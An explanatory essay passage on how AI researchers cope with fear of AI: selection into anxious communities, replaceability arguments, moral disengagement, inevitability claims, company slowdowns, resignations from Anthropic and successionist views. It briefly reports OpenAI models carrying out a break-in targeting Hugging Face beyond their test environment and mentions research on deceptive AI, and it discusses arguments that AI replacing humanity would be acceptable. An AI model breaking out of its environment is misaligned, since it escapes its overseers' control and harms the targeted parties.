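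Talking about the fear can still help. Salamon found that newcomers often benefited from talking to someone who had been through the same disorientation. Conversations about AI become harmful co-rumination when people go over how bad things are without learning or deciding anything. Ilse isn't co-ruminating when she learns how a colleague started enjoying weekends again, or decides which test to run on the new model.

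### Do anxious people join, or do members become anxious?

Anxious and conscientious people may be especially likely to join a community trying to prevent a catastrophe. Even a modest difference in who joins could make the community look harmful, even if it made no one more anxious. If 2,000 of 10,000 graduates are anxious, and 3% of them join compared with 1% of the others, the community gains 60 anxious members and 80 calm ones. About 43% of these new members would be anxious, compared with 20% of all the graduates.

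| | Graduates | Share who join | New members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Not anxious | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 |

About 43% of members would be anxious, compared with 20% of all graduates, although the community had not changed anyone.

Some personal accounts fit this explanation. One of Valentine's readers had been overwhelmed since the age of five by the thought of death and the eventual end of the universe. Another knew two people with a similar spiral of fear about the environment, and thought they were anxious for other reasons but found it more flattering to attribute their anxiety to the planet. Selection could also explain part of the pattern Alexander noticed. The person who denied that the man had caused their crisis added that the man deliberately sought out people with a particular personality, so his friends might have had more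 crises than average even if he had no effect on them.

Selection and influence can also work together. Another reader had found the community during a very difficult period and didn't blame it for their distress. But they thought some of its ideas could push a person in that state into a breakdown. If that's right, a group with many vulnerable members has more reason to be careful about secrecy, overwork and talk of torture, whatever made them vulnerable.

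Belonging to a group with a shared purpose can protect people too. *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz et al., 2022) surveyed 284 students in the United States. Climate anxiety was less strongly linked to symptoms of depression among students who took part in collective action on climate change. Individual action, such as saving energy at home, showed no such pattern. The students were surveyed only once, so perhaps those who were less depressed had more energy to take part. But some of Greenberg's respondents also said that their work had helped them.

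The kind of purpose people have may matter. Valentine remembers the rationalist community of 2011 as excited about what unusually sane and capable people might achieve. He thinks that hope faded and that nothing replaced it except the wish to avoid being killed by AI. In his view, people would be happier and probably do better work if they were also trying to build a future they wanted.

Belonging to several groups may protect people more than belonging to one. In *Social group memberships protect against future depression*, Cruwys and colleagues (2013) used a long-running survey of older adults in England. Among depressed people who belonged to no groups, joining one was associated with a 24% lower risk of relapse, and joining three with a 63% lower risk. Some of this difference may be because people who were already recovering found it easier to join groups. But if the pattern holds for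 younger people, a researcher whose job, friends and home all come from the AI safety community may be less protected than someone who finds them in three separate groups, and she could lose all three in a single quarrel.

Fellowship organisers could test part of this by using a lottery to allocate housing. Fellows who wanted housing would have an equal chance of being offered a place in a house shared with other fellows or a flat elsewhere in the city. The organisers would measure everyone's anxiety before the programme, at the end and a year later. Both groups would start with about the same proportion of anxious people, so if those in the shared houses became more frightened of AI than those in the flats, self-selection couldn't explain the difference.

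## Why do people keep building AI that they fear?

People who fear AI may keep building it because they expect it to do enormous good, because they think a rival would build it anyway, or because they want a share of the wealth before their skills lose value. One person can hold all three reasons. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley's culture, heard each of them from researchers at the leading AI companies.

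### Hope, rivals and the "permanent underclass"

Sun asked researchers, in off-the-record conversations, what they would tell a 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them had no idea, she told 80,000 Hours. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to eliminate jobs on a huge scale within a few years, and some put the chance that it kills everyone at around 10%. Sun said she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed those things about it, so she asked the researchers why they were building AI.

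Hope was probably the most common answer. Many researchers think that if AGI goes well, it will cure every disease, make almost everything cheap and free people from demeaning work. Some expect people to become immortal. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) points out that this hope can make people impatient, because those alive today might die shortly before a utopia arrived, even if a later one would be just as good for future generations.

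Even on those terms, the hope of preventing deaths is a reason to build AI, but not necessarily to build it quickly. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe AGI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to about as many expected deaths among people alive today as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. A researcher who puts that risk at 10%, and cares only about people alive today, should still welcome the delay if a year of safety work would reduce the risk to below about 9.25%.

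Sun was more disturbed that many researchers think someone will build AGI whatever they do, an attitude she summarised as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." A worried researcher at Anthropic may reason that if the company dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so it seems better to stay, try to make the product safer, and earn a lot of money in the meantime.

Some young workers join AI companies because they fear ending up in the *permanent underclass*, the people who would lose their economic power for good once machines could do their jobs. On this view, anyone without shares in a leading AI company is at risk, along with their children. Sun says the phrase is partly an edgy joke and that most people don't literally believe in it, but she has spoken to many young people who chose an AI company over other work because of this fear. A friend studying for a PhD at Berkeley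 told her that about half of the friend's year group had decided to finish early and take such jobs.

High pay could explain much of this without any fear of an underclass, and Sun admits that some people would call it an ordinary desire for money. If the fear is real, these workers, like the survivalists whom Tyler and McGraw compared with antinuclear activists, are preparing to survive the upheaval rather than prevent it. Their work also brings the upheaval closer, which gives the next graduate more reason to join them.

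In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, Sun (2026) says her New York Times essay on the subject drew on more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy specialists. She describes the motives but doesn't report how many people gave each one, so her work doesn't show how common they are.

More systematic interviews confirm that some builders are afraid. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Because only five did not, at least six of the 11 current and former company researchers must have. Eighteen of the 25 said it would make other dangers worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop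 faster than people could understand or control it. Yet OpenAI has made building automated researchers one of its main priorities.

Field and colleagues don't report why these people carry on, but the interviews describe the pressure on their employers. A startup founder pointed out that the companies must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue to get it. Twelve interviewees thought a company might keep its best research systems to itself to preserve its lead. The sample can't show how common any view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.

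### "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have"

When Geoffrey Hinton quit Google, he told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have made his discoveries could mean that they would have made them eventually, or just as soon. Somebody very likely would have made them eventually, since several people independently worked out the basic method for training neural networks. It is more doubtful that they would have done so just as soon, because Hinton kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field had lost interest. If today's AI had arrived a decade later without him, the world would have had that extra time to prepare.

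For an engineer deciding whether to leave, the excuse can be turned into a calculation:

*work removed = 1 − chance of an equally able replacement*

Suppose an engineer named Marek maintains an AI company's training software, and if he quit, there is a 90% chance that someone just as good would replace him. His leaving would remove, on average, a tenth of one person's work, which the company would hardly notice, but he would give up his salary and his friends at the office.

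The calculation changes if many engineers leave together, because the company runs out of equally able replacements. If it can find only 45 that year, for example, it can't fully replace a group of more than 45.

| Engineers who leave | Replacements found | Work removed (in engineers) | Work removed per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 0.55 |
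| 500 | 45 | 455 | 0.91 |

After the first 50, every departure removes a whole engineer's work. Marek's estimate of a tenth may be right if he leaves alone, but it's far too low if 499 colleagues leave with him.

Even a lone departure may matter more than the formula implies, because replacements have to come from somewhere. If Marek's successor comes from a rival AI company, that company has a vacancy too, and may fill it from another rival. If *s* is the share of replacements who come from other AI companies, and every vacancy has the same 90% chance of being filled, the industry's total loss is:

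*0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × s)*

If every replacement comes from outside the industry, the loss is still a tenth of an engineer. It rises to 0.18 of an engineer if half the replacements come from rivals, and to a whole engineer if all of them do, because one job eventually goes unfilled. This matters most for well-known researchers. Sun mentions pay packages of $100 million to lure people from rival companies, and companies wouldn't offer that much for someone they could easily replace.

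Leaving could also do harm if Marek is more careful than his successor would be. He might, for example, be the one who insists on finding out why a safety test failed before a training run continues. But this argument for staying conflicts with the excuse that he is replaceable, because he makes the company safer only if an equally able replacement would act differently. He could be replaceable as a programmer but not as a critic, in which case he should be able to name something that went differently because he was there.

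If he then joins an alignment team, the team gains his work but loses the work of whoever it would have hired instead. That loss matters when a programme such as MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants.

Some people would refuse the work even if refusing changed nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he declines, another scientist will take the job and pursue it with more zeal. Adding up the consequences suggests that George should accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

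### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people come to do things they would normally condemn. He argued that they usually keep their moral standards but stop applying them to a particular activity, which he called *moral disengagement*. One way he described is to *displace* responsibility onto an authority or circumstances. Another is to *diffuse* it among so many people that nobody feels answerable.

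In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which nobody received. Students who believed that the shock would be the average of the levels chosen by three people chose stronger shocks than students who believed that they alone set the level.

People at an AI company have many opportunities to do both. An engineer who says that competition forces the company to hurry is displacing responsibility onto its rivals, whose engineers can say the same about his company. Responsibility is also easy to diffuse when hundreds of people contribute to a model. Marek, for example, decides whether a group of chips should restart after a fault, but he has never decided how powerful the next model should be.

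Bandura's list includes other habits that match Sun's interviews, such as justifying harm by a noble purpose (curing all disease) and comparing oneself with somebody worse (a more reckless company). But it also includes ignoring or playing down the harm, and researchers who say their work has a 10% chance of killing everyone don't seem to be doing that. Some also still seem uneasy, since a Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times about colleagues on sick leave.

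The theory explains how a reason can soothe someone's conscience, but the reason may still be true. Competition, for example, may leave a company little choice. Whether people apply their reason consistently is more revealing. If Marek tells his friends that anyone could do his job, then tells his manager that losing him would set the project back six months, he believes at most one of these claims. The company's hiring records would help to show which, because they include how long similar posts stayed empty and whether the work slowed down.

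### The weapons scientists at Livermore

In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear activist, studied the nuclear weapons designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he wrote that they included liberals and churchgoers as well as conservatives. Many had come for the interesting physics and the excellent equipment. They generally believed in deterrence, the idea that nobody would start a nuclear war if the other side could destroy them in return, so they saw their weapons as preventing war.

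New scientists absorbed this outlook gradually. Secrecy made it hard to discuss their work with family and friends, so they mostly discussed it with each other. Each time a bomb tested in the Nevada desert exploded as its designers had predicted, the scientists became more confident that people could control these weapons. Gusterson thought the laboratory taught its members to feel safe around nuclear weapons, while the antinuclear movement taught its members to feel afraid. He didn't think the scientists were all suppressing terror.

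His work is a warning against assuming that anyone who keeps building a dangerous technology must be hiding guilt or fear. AI researchers also enjoy fascinating technical problems, worry about a rival country, and tend to think their own institution is more responsible than others. But the comparison fails in several ways:

- **Use.** Deterrence works only if nobody fires the weapons, whereas AI companies want as many people as possible to use their models.
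- **Expected effect.** Livermore's scientists mostly thought that their work made catastrophe less likely. Some of the researchers Sun met think theirs could cause one.
- **Testing.** An explosion in the desert showed whether a bomb worked. Testing today's AI models can't show how a much more capable system would behave when nobody was able to switch it off.
- **Openness.** A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that its leaders raise worries about self-improving AI themselves and encourage staff to think about them.
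- **Money.** The weapons designers earned salaries and didn't own shares that rose in value with each new bomb.

Livermore's history also counts against the idea that a technology always advances once powerful institutions want it to. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, although many of the laboratory's scientists wanted to continue. But the Soviet Union had already collapsed, so this restraint came after the race had ended.

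### Claims of inevitability in Congress

Politicians have heard from the industry that nobody can stop AI, and have repeated the claim themselves. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) documents this in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, to let society adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once. Leach objects that this contrast leaves out the option of not building it.

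These speakers made different claims. Dally's claim is largely true of what already exists, because nobody can recall an algorithm that thousands of people have downloaded. But training a more powerful model also takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which Dally's own company sells and governments can restrict. Blumenthal was predicting what politicians would do, and as a senator he had some influence over whether his prediction came true.

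Leach also notices that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true if American rules would only move the work to other countries. Anyone who believes that should say so, because that shift would make an international agreement more important.

The study has limits. Leach is a strong critic of the industry, quotes examples without counting how often people made or disputed each claim, and reports inconsistent numbers of witnesses. The study shows that influential people told Congress AI was inevitable, but not that this changed any law.

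In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name extinction or alignment as their biggest concern, so the belief isn't just a comfort for people who don't want to worry. But AI's development has depended more on individual decisions than the belief suggests. Sun recounts that DeepMind was running out of money early on because investors saw no business plan, until Luke Nosek of the venture capital firm Founders Fund backed it because he believed AGI was possible. Another investor might have stepped in, but perhaps years later.

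### Did safety researchers dismiss slowing down too quickly?

AI safety researchers could be as fatalistic as the industry. In 2022 Grace complained that people around her had spent some fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, yet thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had looked at alignment with the same "can't do attitude" in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up. She wasn't certain that slowing AI was a good idea, but she thought people should consider it properly before rejecting it. She acknowledged that her complaint was based on her own conversations.

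Grace listed valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns had held back, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US medicines regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Several countries with very different cultures have avoided genetically engineering people, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These examples show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because governments don't expect human cloning to help them dominate the world. Nuclear weapons are more like AI in that respect, and nine countries have them.

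Grace also questioned whether AI is really an arms race. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each country then does better by building, whatever its rival does. But suppose that any building also brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, at a cost of 10 units to each country. One country's expected results are now:

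| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

With these numbers, building is always better when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%. In between, each country should build if its rival does and hold back otherwise.

Grace warns that the numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of research. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. A country that put the danger at 10%, as some researchers Sun met did, would then have a reason to build only if it expected its rival to build.

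The first column of the table also shows why people race. If the rival is certain to build, holding back gives a worse result (−10) than building (−6), because the danger is just as great and the rival takes everything if both countries survive. Grace replies that a country has other options, such as working on safety and sharing the results. In a more detailed model, with a 7% chance of doom and a rival that spends nothing on safety, the best choice was still to put everything into safety. That model assumes that the rival gets half the benefit of the other side's safety research. If the rival ignored that research, racing would look better.

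Grace argues that slowing AI by even a few years may be worthwhile, because alignment research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Grace also thinks the arguments for speed could turn out to be right. Steady progress might mean fewer sudden jumps, and safety research may be more useful when the systems it studies are more advanced.

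Safety researchers now take slowing AI development much more seriously than they once did. MIRI wants governments to halt the most dangerous work, and the AI company staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow down.

### What can one company achieve by slowing down?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because he thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of China.

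Such narrow gaps also support the argument that one company's restraint achieves little. Rivals keep working, and the delay affects only the initial stage of training one model. If a rival is two weeks behind Anthropic, the world will have equally capable AI at most two weeks later than it otherwise would, however long Anthropic waits.

A careful company that holds back can also lose its influence. Sun argues that Anthropic can refuse to sell to the Chinese government, or to let its most powerful model be used for mass surveillance, because so few companies can build such models. If Anthropic fell far behind, the customers it refused could buy a better product from a less scrupulous company. Amodei similarly argues for continuing because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

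Amodei hopes that Anthropic can also improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own race to build superintelligence also encourages its rivals to build it faster. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

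A delay achieves more if rivals slow down too. Suppose every leading American company delayed all its work on more powerful models for the same six weeks. By Amodei's figures, Chinese companies would still be behind at the end, so the most advanced AI in the world would arrive nearly six weeks later. If Chinese companies kept working at the same speed, four to eight such delays would use up the American lead, and China would have to take part in any further delay for it to work.

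An engineer or the head of a company may be right to say "I cannot stop this alone" and still have no evidence that "this cannot be stopped". A strike can close a factory even though one worker staying at home doesn't.

The difference also doesn't prove that people could stop AI by acting together. Field's interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on self-improving AI, and one company researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

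Some people who think superintelligence is inevitable still think people can choose when it arrives. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying it until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. The group also thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with very little preparation.

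The belief that advanced AI is inevitable can help make it so. Suppose 500 engineers would each leave if the others did, but each assumes the others would stay. All 500 keep working, and anyone watching would conclude that nothing could have stopped them. A pledge to leave that took effect only after 500 people had signed would let them find out whether enough others would leave, without anyone having to quit alone.

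## Do technologists escape instead of acting?

Some technologists do escape from the problem of AI, but much of what looks like escape is not. Escapism relieves distress about a problem without affecting the problem. Other people can rarely see the distress, so they tend to judge by the activity, and writing poetry looks more like running away than testifying to politicians does. In 2026, one researcher left Anthropic planning to pursue a poetry degree and another left and was soon testifying, but their reasons overlapped more than those choices suggest.

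### Two departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until 9 February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter to colleagues, *Why I Left Anthropic*, that he had achieved what he wanted to there. He had studied why AI models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

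He gave several reasons for leaving. He thought the world was in peril from connected crises, of which AI was only one. He had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He also wanted work that suited him better, and mentioned a poetry degree, coaching, and writing that would engage fully with the world's situation.

Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". This is partly because, according to a footnote, Sharma had described the pressures at Anthropic in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. According to The Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he then intended to move back to the UK and become "invisible for a period of time".

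Jacob Coxon had worried about superintelligence since he came across a book about it at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. But he spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend tried to persuade him to stop because the work could be dangerous, but he carried on. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they needed to.

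In May 2026 Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. In July, OpenAI's models carried out a break-in whose targets included Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Coxon then took his concerns to his managers at Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he considered a safety job there, while The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says he moved to safety research a week before he quit. He concluded that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race".

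He left on 8 September, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to that pressure but did not call it fake.

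Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Coxon also appealed to other researchers, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Evan Hubinger backed him publicly, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Marks wrote that the company's more senior employees were more concerned. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

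Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). They proposed a compulsory "kill switch", a special committee on AI, and a pause in advanced development with a ban on superintelligence. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill for a pause and a ban, but it has not become law.

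On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings by video. The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run kill switch, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

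Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this response. The Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many people, and Anthropic disclosed another incident involving its own models in the week he quit. Someone who made the same accusations in a quieter week might have reached far fewer people while trying just as hard to change things.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. *Exit* means leaving, as a customer does by changing brands. *Voice* means complaining or protesting in the hope of improving it. Loyal people tend to try voice before exit.

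Hirschman wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even as they lost customers to lorries. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had left, so few people remained who would complain. AI companies could have the same problem if their most worried researchers leave quietly. The average p(doom) inside a company would fall without anyone changing their mind, and managers would hear fewer objections to the next risky decision.

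Unlike customers who switch to another product, employees who leave an AI company still have to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought people in this position had reason to resign under protest and keep opposing the organization from outside.

Coxon did that, protesting inside Anthropic, then leaving and protesting much more loudly. Sharma's departure was closer to withdrawal, since he gave a general warning and then went silent. But he too had raised concerns inside the company, and he didn't write that trying was useless, as someone resigned to catastrophe would believe. He hoped to practise "courageous speech" and thought that poetry could contribute to how people develop technology. At least by his own account, he was changing his method, though a reader may doubt that poetry can make that contribution.

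Joe Benton, who had been on the UK's International Mathematical Olympiad team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that the public is unlikely to support restraint while the most advanced AI is invisible to outsiders, and that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone else knowing. He wanted companies to disclose more about their progress and near-misses, and to submit to independent checks.

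His move combined exit, voice and continued technical work. It also meant that Anthropic lost someone who might have objected in a meeting, a drawback Hirschman would have recognised. Whether METR gained more than Anthropic lost depends on how much Anthropic listened to him, which outsiders can't easily judge.

### Retirement, university and children

People who stay in their jobs may still change their private lives because of short timelines. In 2025 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told The Atlantic that he didn't put money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told the magazine that he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could use such savings, if people were still here.

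Either extinction or abundance could make savings useless, so spending the money now can be reasonable. But it takes a very confident forecast. Suppose Ilse, the imaginary model tester, is 30 and can either spend $1,000 or invest it until she is 65. At 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $5,500:

*expected value = chance the money will be useful × $1,000 × 1.05³⁵*

| Chance the money will be useless | Expected value at 65 |
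|---|---|
| 10% | about $5,000 |
| 30% | about $3,900 |
| 82% | about $1,000 |
| 95% | about $280 |

If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and ignores the chance of abundance, she should keep saving. Spending the money would be better only if she thought it was more than about 82% likely to be useless later. Even then she might save something, because being poor at 65 would probably hurt her more than an extra $1,000 would please her now.

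Fear of nuclear war may have had a similar effect. The economist Joel Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock, scientists' symbolic measure of the danger, stood closer to midnight. The comparison covered only a few decades, in which much else about the economy changed. In 1993 he and the political scientist Bruce Russett found a similar link in a survey of individuals, which is better evidence.

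University students have made more visible changes. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had taken permanent leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Short timelines also led Adam Kaufman to leave Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep deceptive AI systems under control. His brother, roommate and girlfriend had taken leave for the same reason, but all three were working for OpenAI, which was bringing AGI closer.

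Another Harvard graduate told Forbes that each year at university is a year lost from a career that AI may soon end. A person can reason this way without believing that AI will cause human extinction. In 2026, Jasmine Sun heard about Berkeley doctoral students who planned to finish early and join AI companies. They may have had the same reason, or they may have wanted the salary.

Accounts of people postponing children come mostly from conversations and forum posts, and they rarely include enough detail to show whether the reason was AI, money, housing or the lack of a suitable partner. People who expect advanced AI soon also don't always see parenthood as a mistake. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, who works in the effective altruism community, wrote about bringing up her children while unsure whether the world was about to become much worse or much better.

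No survey shows how common these choices are among technologists. The closest is a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, which didn't measure how many had left university. Half worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and 40% thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Asking about intentions wouldn't be enough, because people don't always act on them. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 young people in ten countries, 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, but many hesitant people become parents. Researchers would need to ask technologists for their timelines, then check several years later who had saved, graduated or had a child.

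### Are alignment researchers avoiding the hard problems?

People can also escape into work. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, published on LessWrong in December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared the field to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth thought most AI safety researchers chose problems because they were easy, even though other problems were more likely to decide whether humanity survived. In his account, a newcomer looks at the hard problems, finds them painful to think about, flinches, and comes up with a reason why something easier matters. Easier work also produces results that funders can understand, so the people who do it get grants and recruit students, while those who stay with a hard problem have little to show for it. He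 proposed recruiting people with stronger technical training, such as physicists, who would be more likely to make progress and so have less reason to flinch.

Ilse might have to choose between two projects. In the first, she would try to work out how anyone would know that a system much cleverer than its testers was deceiving them. In the second, she would measure how often today's models agree with a user who keeps repeating a false claim. The first might give her nothing in three years, while the second might give her a paper in three months and a pleasant feeling of progress.

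The reply to Wentworth is that science usually advances through problems people can solve. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" in 1967, and argued that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. The mathematician Richard Hamming thought a problem was important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he thought physicists were right not to work on time travel. Geneticists mapped genes on the chromosomes of fruit flies decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and that modest work helped later researchers answer the question. MIRI, by contrast, worked directly on the hard problems, and its research programme was unsuccessful.

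But researchers can report progress on tractable problems every month for years without getting closer to their larger goal. Stuart Dreyfus, whose brother Hubert was the philosopher shunned at MIT, compared early claims about AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the danger comes from. If humanity can survive only by solving one very hard problem, improvements elsewhere achieve almost nothing until someone solves it. If some catastrophes would start with ordinary failures, tractable work can prevent those catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that ordinary failures matter, since better isolation of the test environment could have stopped it, but it doesn't show that better isolation would contain a far more capable system.

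Wentworth's claim about flinching is harder to assess than his claim about priorities. He can point to the popularity of easier problems, but they would also be popular in a field full of people who agreed with Medawar. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could predict before each project how its result would help with a specific hard problem, and independent judges could check the predictions two years later. A researcher whose projects never helped, and who always found a new reason to continue, would fit Wentworth's description much better than one who changed direction.

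### Successionism

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the beings in charge. Some critics see it as a way of making peace with a frightening future.

Sun told 80,000 Hours about a man at a conference who said everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, while he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. Qureshi, summarizing the interview, describes a smaller group of researchers with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to AI taking charge or even prefer it. Sun doesn't think this belief is common inside the AI companies. It still troubles her, because safety policy is hard to advance when prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control, and because so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal preferences matter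 a great deal.

Before the current fear of AI, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought people could take pride in them, as parents do when their children surpass them. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital minds.

Successionists have several different arguments:

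- **Better lives.** The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the cost to themselves is fairly small. If artificial beings could have better lives than humans, he concluded, people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.
- **Inevitability.** Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, gave four premises in a 2025 interview. Humanity has no unified authority that could agree on a course; researchers will work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to regard their successors as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.
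- **A worthy successor.** The writer Daniel Faggella would hand the future only to an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to determine the future. This gives him a reason to care a great deal about which AI gets built.

Shiller's argument requires machines whose lives go well for them. If AI systems have no experiences, replacing humanity would leave nobody to enjoy the better world. Even if they do have experiences, the billions of people alive today might not consider their own extinction a small loss. Sutton's premises, if true, support a prediction but don't show that the outcome would be good, and he relies on people changing their attitude to welcome it. The comparison with children has a similar gap, since parents don't normally expect their children to push them aside while they are still alive.

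These weaknesses don't show that successionists believe what they do for comfort, but Jan Kulveit proposes a reason to suspect it in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. People who help to build AI and recognise its risks find the combination painful to think about, so they are more likely to keep and repeat ideas that make them feel better, such as those that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. These ideas can spread this way without anyone inventing them cynically.

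This is a plausible account of how successionism might spread, but it hasn't been tested. It fits Moravec badly, since he wrote with enthusiasm when few people were distressed about AI. Researchers could test it by interviewing people before and after they became successionists. If most had been anxious and then felt better, without having come across any new argument, Kulveit would probably be right about them. Relief alone wouldn't show this, because someone sincerely persuaded that machines would have wonderful lives would feel better too.

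### Hopes of salvation

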